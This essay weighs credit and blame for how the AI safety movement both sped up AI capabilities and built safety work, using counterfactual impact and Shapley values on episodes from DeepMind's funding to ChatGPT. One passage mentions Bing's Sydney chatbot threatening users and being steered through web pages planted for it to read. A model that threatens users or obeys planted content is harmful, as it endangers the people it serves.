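# Credit and blame for jointly caused AI outcomes: counterfactual impact, Shapley values and causal responsibility

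## The problem of dividing results that many actors caused

Few large results have a single cause. A new industry or scientific field grows out of the work of thousands of people, and praising or blaming one group among them requires a rule for how much of the result to attribute to that group. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules. These disagree, sometimes so much that a group can be responsible for the whole result under one rule and none of it under another.

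One dispute about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which rule is used to divide credit and blame. From about 2000, a small number of people argued that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and they helped build a research field to prevent one. Critics, many of them from inside that field, argue that the same people sped up the development of the technology they feared. Both claims could be true, and many other people contributed to both results.

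### The movement, and what came of it

"The movement" here means the writers, organisers, researchers and funders who promoted concern about catastrophic AI risk from about 2000 to the late 2010s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the breadth of a human mind) as a threat to humanity's existence. The paper also credits a large influence to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI risk movement spread its ideas mainly through online community-building, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026),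 though hostile to the movement, describes much the same people, with common commitments, common methods and overlapping funders. They never had a single leadership, and they disagreed about strategy.

Acceleration is how much earlier frontier AI capabilities (those of the most advanced systems at a given date) arrived because of some actor, which can be a person, an organisation or a whole community. If a system that appeared in 2022 would otherwise have appeared in 2024, the acceleration is two years. Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that nobody can observe when the system would otherwise have appeared. The acceleration can also change over time. Some safety researchers at AI companies argued that early progress uses up the easy gains and so slows later progress, in which case a lead of two years in 2022 might shrink to a few months by 2030.

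Safety gains are the added people, research, institutions and public attention that lower the risk from advanced AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists several candidates from the movement's period: a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, a set of principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar that several thousand AI researchers signed, and new research centres such as the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. A new institute counts as a gain only if it lowers the risk. Not all the gains are due to the movement. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies began funding it. The movement's share of the credit for that money depends partly on whether those governments would have acted without two decades of campaigning.

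The movement gets both the credit and the blame because both results came from its field-building, the recruiting, funding, teaching and publishing meant to create a community working on a problem. Telling able and wealthy people that AGI was possible, and perhaps near, gave the safety field its researchers and donors, but it also interested people who then decided to build AGI themselves. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post that the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced. Yudkowsky had publicly accused companies like OpenAI of endangering everyone, so Altman's reply is partly a taunt, but it is also testimony from someone who was there. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats two of the post's claims, that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet their first funder and that he influenced the decision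 to start OpenAI.

AI safety and capabilities work then stayed close together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares this to a world where Greenpeace and Exxon are two branches of one friendly profession, whose members go to the same parties and sometimes change jobs. When that essay was written, two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI capabilities. Looking back on this history in *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at both companies, writes that people in the field often sense something went wrong but "don't know how to allocate responsibility", apart from blaming Altman and sometimes Elon Musk.

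Any allocation of credit or blame has to account for how many other people were involved. When OpenAI had about 400 staff, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* generously counted 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. Headcount is weak evidence of influence, since a few well-placed people can matter more than many others, but these numbers still make it hard to hold the safety movement solely responsible for modern AI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, one of the sharper critiques of the movement, concedes that it was not solely responsible for the GPT language models. Ilya Sutskever directed the scaling work at OpenAI, and several of the managers who pushed it forward never committed to safety.

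### Overdetermined outcomes and jointly necessary actors

Suppose two neighbours, neither aware of the other, both phone the fire brigade about a house fire. Either call would have brought the engine, so its arrival is overdetermined, meaning that several actors would each have been enough to cause it. Now suppose two people carry a piano upstairs, and neither could have moved it alone. They are jointly necessary, meaning that the outcome fails if any one of them is missing.

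The obvious way to measure a contribution is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Courts ask something similar when they consider whether a loss would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. By this test, neither neighbour made a difference, because the other's call would still have saved the house. Their contributions add up to zero, even though the house is standing because people phoned. Each piano carrier made all the difference, because the piano would not have gone upstairs without both of them, so their contributions add up to two pianos when only one was moved. With ten neighbours and ten carriers, the totals would be zero and ten.

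Most real events mix the two structures. The rescue also needed a fire crew, and in a village with one station nobody could have replaced it. If credit depends on whether the rescue would have happened without each party, the crew gets all of it and the callers get none. Timing matters too. If the second neighbour would have phoned ten minutes after the first, the first call prevented only ten minutes of burning, which might have meant a scorched kitchen or the loss of the roof. The claim that the movement accelerated AI has this form, since hardly anyone in the dispute claims that advanced AI would never have come without the movement.

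It is harder to say how far others would have filled the gap. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, because training a language model at that time took only a handful of graphics processors. This suggests that the outcome was overdetermined. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models, or wanted to, when people from the movement pushed OpenAI to do it. This suggests a necessary actor. Both may be right, since many people could have had the idea even if few were ready to pay for testing it at full size. Neither writer can show what would have happened otherwise, and henryaj admits that the whole thing might have happened anyway.

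The neighbours' problem also arises among people who came out of the movement. In the second post of *What just happened?*, Ngo suspects that the team behind ChatGPT justified releasing it by saying that somebody else would otherwise do the same. He argues that the most likely "somebody else" was researchers at another company who also professed to care about safety and were excusing their own work in the same way. If he is right, each company could truthfully report that it had changed little, even though together they had changed a great deal. His charge also applies to the period after the late 2010s and to laboratory staff whom a strict definition of the movement might exclude, so the choice of definition considerably affects the shares of credit and blame.

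### Causing, valuing and blaming

Arguments about the movement often fail to separate three questions: what it caused, how good or bad that was, and whether it acted well given what it knew. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A neighbour who sees thick smoke and phones the fire brigade causes an engine to come. If the smoke was from a barbecue and the engine hits a parked car on the way, the call had a bad result, but the neighbour still did the right thing. Another neighbour who watches a real fire and does nothing because he can't be bothered may cause no harm if someone else phones, but he still deserves blame.

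Ngo separates causing, valuing and blaming more carefully than most people in this debate. He insists that safety researchers did much to advance the frontier. He doesn't claim to be confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably reason about consequences on that scale. His blame is still severe. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. This criticism would hold even if acceleration had been harmless, but it would be weaker if the movement had accelerated nothing, because then nobody would have produced the opposite of what they intended.

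His readers disagree with him on different points. One commenter under *What just happened?* accepts that the field advanced AI capabilities more than safety but disputes the blame, and suggests that capabilities were just much easier to advance. If so, it isn't clear anyone made a mistake, since no available course may have led to a better balance. Another commenter disagrees about value, and thinks the acceleration may have produced something worthwhile, a leading AI company that worries about losing control of AI and does more safety research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place.

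*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a longer reply to Ngo, assesses the movement's blame by considering what else it could have done at each stage. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) The reply finds few realistic alternatives. The best is a joint promise by the three leading companies to stop at an agreed level of capability, which, according to the reply, would probably have needed outside pressure that may have been scarce. If so, the movement could have caused real harm and still have chosen about as well as it was able to. The argument relies heavily on guesses about company politics, but it rightly requires critics to show that a better choice was available at the time.

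### Setting acceleration against safety gains

Judging the movement as a whole requires subtracting the harm done by acceleration from the value of the safety gains. Acceleration is measured in years, while safety gains come as researchers, results, institutions and public attention, so both must first be converted to a common unit. One candidate is the change in the probability of catastrophe. If *A* is the acceleration in years, *c* the harm done by each year of it, and *G* the value of the safety gains, the net result is *G* − *cA*.

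Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the movement brought frontier AI forward by one year and that its safety gains cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. If a year of acceleration adds two points of risk, the movement lowered the risk by one point overall. If a year adds four points, the movement raised it by one point, even though the history is the same. The net effect changes sign when *c* passes *G*/*A*, here three points a year.

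People who know the field well disagree about *c*, and some doubt that it is positive. Those who think early progress makes later progress slower and less abrupt can regard some acceleration as a benefit. Ngo finds this reasoning slippery. He says that on the most basic model of progress, things take time, and doing some earlier lets people do more later. A commenter on his first post adds that earlier AI leaves less time for "serial" research, which has to be done step by step, so adding staff doesn't speed it up.

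Comparing ratios of alignment progress to capabilities progress does not remove the need for a common unit. Ngo describes the community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, which suggests judging it by how much alignment progress the world got for each unit of capabilities progress. One of his commenters asks what that ratio would have been with no public attempt at alignment research, and reasonably doubts whether a ratio is the right measure. For example, the world might have had 10 units of safety research and 100 of capabilities without the movement, and 20 and 300 with it. The ratio would then have fallen from one in ten to one in fifteen, while the amount of safety research doubled. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the danger follows the ratio or the absolute amounts, and answering that requires the common unit. No one has measured such a unit, and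 the numerical comparison further on assumes one.

### Three families of method

Counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the actor. The Shapley value comes from the branch of game theory that studies how groups divide what they produce together. It averages an actor's added value over every order in which the actors could have joined, so the shares always add up to the total. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed accounts of causal responsibility and blame for judging whether an actor was a cause at all, how close its action came to being decisive, and how much of that it should have expected when it acted.

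## What the movement is said to have caused

Every method of dividing credit depends on who did what, what other people were doing at the time, and what would probably have happened otherwise. For the movement, the dates, grants and published experiments are well established, but accounts of motives and of arguments inside companies come mostly from participants who are remembering events years later and have reputations to protect, and from two journalists, Karen Hao in *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby in *The Infinity Machine*. Ngo draws on both books in *What just happened?*, though he thinks each is only partly right.

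### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. Peter Thiel became their first large backer. He also funded Yudkowsky's institute and its conference, the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis and Legg both spoke in 2010. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is based on this connection. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, invested as well. According to Ngo, Legg was an early member of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, and gave talks warning about AGI before DeepMind existed.

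It is much less clear how much depended on these contacts. DeepMind also found investors with no link to the movement, including Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it already had its own deep-learning group and had bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, and Google might have hired many of the same researchers one by one. The movement's help could have been decisive in 2010 but made little difference to the state of AI ten years later.

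### The founding and early funding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AGI safe and prevent a single company from controlling it. In a May 2015 email, made public through their later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Both men had publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Google's main AGI project was DeepMind, so if the movement helped DeepMind get started, it also helped create the rival that worried OpenAI's founders.

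Besides worry, OpenAI drew on Musk's money and fame, Greg Brockman's recruitment of the first team, and Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead the research. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Hao lists OpenAI's billionaire origins, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, network and talent for raising money, and concludes that the race to build ever larger models could only have begun at OpenAI. On her account, several factors were jointly necessary, and the movement supplied one of them, the ideology. Ngo thinks she is wrong, because computing power was getting cheaper every year and somebody would eventually have trained large models. Not everyone in the movement approved of OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected to the project early on.

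In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. OpenAI has since put its total donations at about $135 million, which would make the grant a little over a fifth. That is a large share for one donor, but the grant hardly mattered financially after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It might have mattered more in 2018, when Musk left the board and OpenAI needed money. The strongest case that the grant accelerated AI development therefore covers perhaps two years, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have shrunk without it.

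The grant may also have improved safety, since it bought a say in how OpenAI was run. In November 2023 a board that included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, dismissed Altman, who returned within a week.

### Safety-motivated staff and the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alec Radford and Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT model, in 2018. Ngo argues that Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then drove the scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and justified it largely by saying that alignment research needed stronger models. In a 2019 interview that supports this, Amodei told Hao he wanted a language model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Mallaby quotes Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher, as recalling that the team struggled to get its models to obey instructions and decided to make the models stronger.

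The clearest evidence concerns GPT-3. In a passage that henryaj quotes, Hao writes that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. If Hao is right, a smaller GPT-3 was a real option inside OpenAI, and a safety researcher did a lot to rule it out. His motives were mixed, though, as Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

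People in the movement disagreed about aggressive scaling. Mallaby names Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, as one of three researchers whose taste for it set off the race. But Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy internally. Mallaby may therefore be blaming someone who argued against the strategy and lost.

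Much of what GPT-3 needed came from outside the movement. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, in 2017. Nvidia trained a language model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion early in 2020. GPT-3 followed a few months later with 175 billion. Other companies were already building larger models, which counts against henryaj's doubt that anyone else wanted to, but OpenAI made the tenfold jump in size.

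A second charge concerns the scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. henryaj argues that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run without this assurance. Amodei's team published its paper on scaling laws in January 2020, but researchers at Baidu had reported similar regularities in 2017. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to withhold the paper. He withdrew the criticism after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

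The most serious acceleration claim is probably that the movement sped up the scaling of language models. Christiano, who defends much of what the safety researchers did, comes close to agreeing. In the comments on his own defence of human-feedback training, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact is that safety-motivated people helped to train language models. Estimates of the size of the effect are rough. One commenter on Ngo's post, who thinks AI progress was coming anyway, gave an upper bound of 24 to 48 months for the movement's total acceleration, without explaining how they reached that figure.

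### Human-feedback training and ChatGPT

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train it to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose techniques later went into ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

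The movement's part in developing RLHF is easy to document. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and published the first results that year. Irving led a larger team that applied the method to language models, and when he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. Filan (2021) introduced Christiano on a podcast as a former head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The same alignment team produced the InstructGPT paper.

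It is disputed whether this work mattered much to ChatGPT. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argues that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, that cruder fixes can also do a lot, and that RLHF was not very important to the commercial value of AI at the time. He attributes ChatGPT's success to OpenAI having trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, to how easy it was to try, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. In his view, the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues. He also thinks early work on RLHF did little to speed things up, because AI companies would have adopted it sooner or later.

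He also wildly guesses (his words) that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The estimate covers only his own work, so it can't be applied to the whole movement.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first found that figure totally unreasonable, but he was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% once it was clear that Habryka was counting against total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated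 that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go straight into building AGI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its impact.

Ngo replied to Christiano in August 2026 by citing OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo added in brackets that the larger model had also had supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would be very damaging to Christiano's case. He thinks supervised fine-tuning is nearly as good as RLHF, but the result would show that using RLHF instead was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size.

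The original paper doesn't support this interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues list plain GPT-3 and GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning as separate models, and their headline claim compares the 1.3-billion-parameter model with plain GPT-3. Ngo cites the paper's first figure, which uses the supervised model as the baseline for scoring all the others. The small model's win over plain GPT-3 shows that some training on human examples or rankings helps a great deal, which Christiano doesn't deny.

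A better comparison in the same paper also favours Ngo, though less dramatically. At the full size of 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time, give or take two points. If the two were equally good, the figure would be 50%. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's "nearly as well", at least in the raters' judgment. However, the figure measures how often people preferred one answer, not by how much, so a model that was always slightly better would score 100%.

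Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, raised a different objection to Ngo's evidence. InstructGPT was trained on the contractors' preferences, so it may have learned to please them in particular. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded in the comments that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues partly addresses the objection. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show that the wider public shares the contractors' tastes. The hundredfold figure is also doubtful as a measure of ability, because the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on a test of truthfulness.

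None of these experiments tested Christiano's claim, which was about dialogue. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts customers sent, and the supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts. If OpenAI had decided to build ChatGPT without RLHF, it could have paid for many more examples, all of them conversations. Habryka doubts this would have worked, because he thinks good examples are hard to produce and give the company less control over what the model says in awkward situations.

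He and Ngo both point to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for threatening and arguing with users. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka takes it as an example of what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF, and calls it economically unviable. But the guess about its training is unconfirmed, and users could steer Sydney by planting pages for it to find when it searched the web. One commenter also noted that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney is therefore weak evidence that RLHF was necessary. It does fit another commenter's suggestion that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers and more in avoiding terrible ones, and a large company probably cares more about avoiding terrible ones.

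Comparing OpenAI's models from 2022 doesn't settle it either. Text-davinci-002 had supervised training on the outputs people rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, had RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them. A user who had run small Turing tests found text-davinci-002 unimpressive and ChatGPT much better. The comparison is also imperfect because choosing the outputs people rated highest is itself a kind of human feedback.

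From this evidence, I think RLHF mattered more to ChatGPT than Christiano allows, but nobody has shown that it was indispensable. Christiano and Habryka also disagree about whether the movement was indispensable to RLHF. Christiano argues that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replies that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety, and that no other company focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used RLHF to build a chatbot, Sparrow, by autumn 2022, but Irving led that work. All three systems therefore trace back to one small group of people, so we can't tell from them what companies would have done without that group.

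Ngo makes a similar point about WebGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor, which let a model look things up on the internet. Schulman argued that this would make models more honest, and several alignment researchers joined him. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

If companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, the early start also did less for safety. Christiano answers that it let researchers move on to the next step, methods for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. Ngo thinks that step more or less never happened. Christiano concedes in part, saying that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3, so researchers could have waited, and that he misjudged the model size the methods needed by about a factor of a hundred.

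### DeepMind's first language models

DeepMind came late to language models. Ngo, who worked there from 2018, remembers that the few people who took AGI seriously expected it to come from agents learning in virtual worlds, and that the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Mallaby credits Irving with changing this. When Irving arrived from OpenAI, he told his new colleagues that they had to do better, and he disagreed with Hassabis, arguing that language already contains much of what people have learned from the physical world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Sparrow followed, and Ngo considers it important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. Hassabis has said he expected RLHF to fail because it was too easy, but it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot.

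Ngo and Mallaby describe the same turning point, though Ngo relies partly on Mallaby, so their accounts are not fully independent. It was a turning point for DeepMind, not for Google as a whole. Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, had invented the transformer and by 2020 was building its own large language models and chatbots without Irving's help. If DeepMind had stayed out, Google would still have had language models when ChatGPT arrived. Irving's part therefore looks quite replaceable, unless DeepMind's entry pushed the rest of Google to hurry, and I know of no evidence that it did.

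Irving has since left for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He still thought the case for it was often correct, but found it uncomfortable to live with day to day.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The movement played a larger part in this than in any earlier episode. The founders justified the company on safety grounds, Tallinn led its first large investment round, and much of its early staff came from the movement. Anthropic would almost certainly not exist without the movement.

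AI would not necessarily be less advanced if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, where they would presumably have gone on scaling models, as Amodei had been doing. Any extra acceleration would have to come from competition, with OpenAI and Google moving faster because a third company was close behind. Ngo regards Anthropic's racing as an attempt to solve a problem that Amodei's earlier racing had helped to create. However, Anthropic seems to have had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and to have kept it from the public to avoid speeding up the race, though henryaj notes that a private preview existed. This explanation for withholding it comes from Amodei himself. One of Ngo's commenters thinks the decision may have been among the most consequential in the history of AI safety, and would like to hear the explanation from somebody with less at stake.

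Ngo also objects to what Anthropic counted as safety research. Its first paper proposed training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Few such assistants existed, so in his view the company was inventing the product to have something to align. This work then went into Claude, the company's chatbot.

### Safety gains

The gains are harder to list than the acceleration, because they include no single event like the launch of ChatGPT. The easiest gain to count is the growth in the number of people working on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40% a year. About 600 of the 1,100 work in technical research. The movement deserves most of the credit for the early years, since almost nobody else was paying for this work. After ChatGPT,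 universities, governments and companies had their own reasons to hire. The headcount also includes safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whose work makes commercial products better.

That overlap also affects the research. The InstructGPT paper is as much evidence of a safety gain as of acceleration. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test. On tasks where the prompt contained all the facts, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no improvement on bias, and it was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text when asked to. A commenter on Ngo's post who co-wrote the study *Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks the team tested closely tracked general ability, so progress on those benchmarks might have happened without any safety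 research.

There is better evidence for some other work. Ngo harshly criticises most alignment research at the companies, but praises early work by Chris Olah's team at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Sceptics reply that companies have commercial reasons to understand their own products and would have done this research anyway. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks Ngo underrates the gains. He points out that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that people can roughly follow their reasoning in plain language, and that they are useful for tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of it to luck.

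Any tally of the movement's effects that starts from published results will miss the gains from holding ideas back, and probably can't measure them either. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, says that at a retreat in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish and went back to theory. He says one gets approximately no credit for steps not taken, and that his group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A researcher connected with EleutherAI, a volunteer AI group, also pushed it not to publicise the trick of asking models to reason step by step, but now doubts that this delayed anything. Other people found these ideas soon afterwards.

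The movement's strongest institutional gain is perhaps independent evaluation. METR, which tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, grew out of a project at Christiano's research centre, and it is hard to imagine it without the movement. The movement also supplied some of the ideas and senior staff for the UK's AI Security Institute, but the British government founded it and pays for it. Some critics believe that even evaluation speeds up AI development, because METR's widely quoted measurements of progress encourage investors and companies.

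Company policies have a less secure record. In 2023 Anthropic, advised by METR, published a policy to stop scaling if it couldn't meet certain safety standards. OpenAI and DeepMind followed with less strict policies, and several governments then persuaded more companies to write their own. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its policy to avoid slowing down, and it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. The policies still commit companies to some testing and reporting that they might not otherwise have done, but the commitments that would have slowed development have proved the weakest.

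The movement also changed what people inside companies could say. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff recalls that around 2018 the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Staff could publish more about AI safety without censure only after months of internal lobbying. The writer names Irving among the people whose arrival helped. The account is anonymous and covers one company, but it is first-hand.

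Government interest is the largest gain and the hardest to attribute. The movement had spent years preparing the arguments and the people, and it helped to organise the public warnings of spring 2023. But 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year, and ChatGPT frightened many politicians who had never heard of the movement. If safety researchers did bring ChatGPT forward, the act they are blamed for also earns them some of the credit for the government response. These gains can also be lost, as when a new US administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025.

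The table below sorts the episodes by structure. It counts a result as overdetermined even if others would probably have produced it later.

| Episode | Actors | Structure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first funding (2010) | Founders, including Legg; Thiel; Tallinn; other investors | Unclear | Strong for the contacts, weak for their effect |
| OpenAI's founding (2015) | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever; Bostrom and Yudkowsky as influences | Jointly necessary on Hao's account; overdetermined on Ngo's | Strong for the motive, moderate for the rest |
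| Open Philanthropy's grant (2017) | Open Philanthropy; Musk and other donors; later Microsoft | Probably overdetermined | Strong for the sum, weak for its effect |
| Scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2019–2020) | Amodei, Irving; Radford, Sutskever; Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Direction overdetermined; date and size unclear | Moderate: participants' and journalists' accounts |
| RLHF and ChatGPT (2017–2022) | Christiano, Irving, Leike; Schulman; OpenAI's management | Unclear | Strong for the technique's effect on InstructGPT, weak for ChatGPT without it |
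| DeepMind's language models (2020–2022) | Irving, Rae; Hassabis; Google Brain | Overdetermined for Google, unclear for DeepMind | Moderate |
| Anthropic's founding (2021) | Amodei and colleagues; Tallinn and other investors | Jointly necessary for the company; unclear for acceleration | Strong for the company, weak for acceleration |
| Growth of the safety field | Movement; later universities, companies, governments | Jointly necessary at first, increasingly overdetermined | Moderate: estimates of headcount |
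| Safety research | Movement; company laboratories; academics | Unclear, and varies by topic | Mixed |
| Evaluation bodies | METR; British and US governments | Jointly necessary | Moderate |
| Company safety policies | Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, DeepMind; governments | Jointly necessary | Strong for their existence, weak for their effect |
| Government interest | Movement; ChatGPT and its publicity; politicians | Unclear | Weak for the movement's share |

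## Counterfactual impact: comparing the world with and without an actor

Counterfactual impact is the simplest of the three methods, and Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a formula:

*Counterfactual impact (actor) = Value (world) − Value (world without the actor)*

The world without the actor includes whatever other people would have done to fill the gap. Suppose a surgeon saves 50 patients a year, and if she had chosen another career, her hospital would have hired someone who saved 48. Her counterfactual impact is two patients a year. Replaceability is the extent to which others would have produced the same result without the actor, so she is highly replaceable.

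William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, defends this way of counting in his book *Doing Good Better*. In a passage quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, he writes that "what matters is not who does good but whether good is done", and he measures a person's achievement against what would have happened anyway. The same post gives an example from Benjamin Todd. A bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim with CPR, but damages their spine through lack of training. Although the bystander saved a life, the paramedics would have saved it without causing the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact was to damage the victim's spine.

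Counterfactual impact is the standard measure for choosing between actions because it ranks them in the same order as the worlds they lead to. Suppose a donor can fund a clinic, fund a school or do nothing, and the resulting worlds are worth 130, 120 and 100 units. Measured against doing nothing, the clinic has an impact of 30 and the school 20. Subtracting the same 100 from every option doesn't change their order, so the option with the largest impact also leads to the best world.

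### Shares that do not add up

The formula works less well for dividing credit. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a project that costs $2,000 would produce 15 units of good. Both give their money, and the project would fail without either contribution, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units. Their impacts add up to 30 units, but the project produced only 15.

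The sum of counterfactual impacts can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. Sempere reasons that if Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented it, so Newton's counterfactual impact is zero. Leibniz's is zero for the same reason, so their impacts add up to zero even though calculus was invented. Dividing each person's impact by the number of people involved would correct the donors' total, giving each donor 7.5, but it would leave Newton and Leibniz at zero.

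Alice's 15 is the difference between a world where both donors gave and one where only Bob did. Bob's 15 is the difference between the world where both gave and one where only Alice did. Because these are different comparisons, their results need not add up to 15, the difference the pair made together.

Someone who uses counterfactual impact only to make decisions never needs to add it to anyone else's. If Bob has already donated, all 15 units depend on Alice's $1,000, so she should count all of them. If she counted only 7.5, her Shapley share when both donors' choices are still open, she would choose a rival project worth 10, and the world would lose five units. Similarly, a mathematician who was certain that Newton was about to publish calculus would have done better to work on something else.

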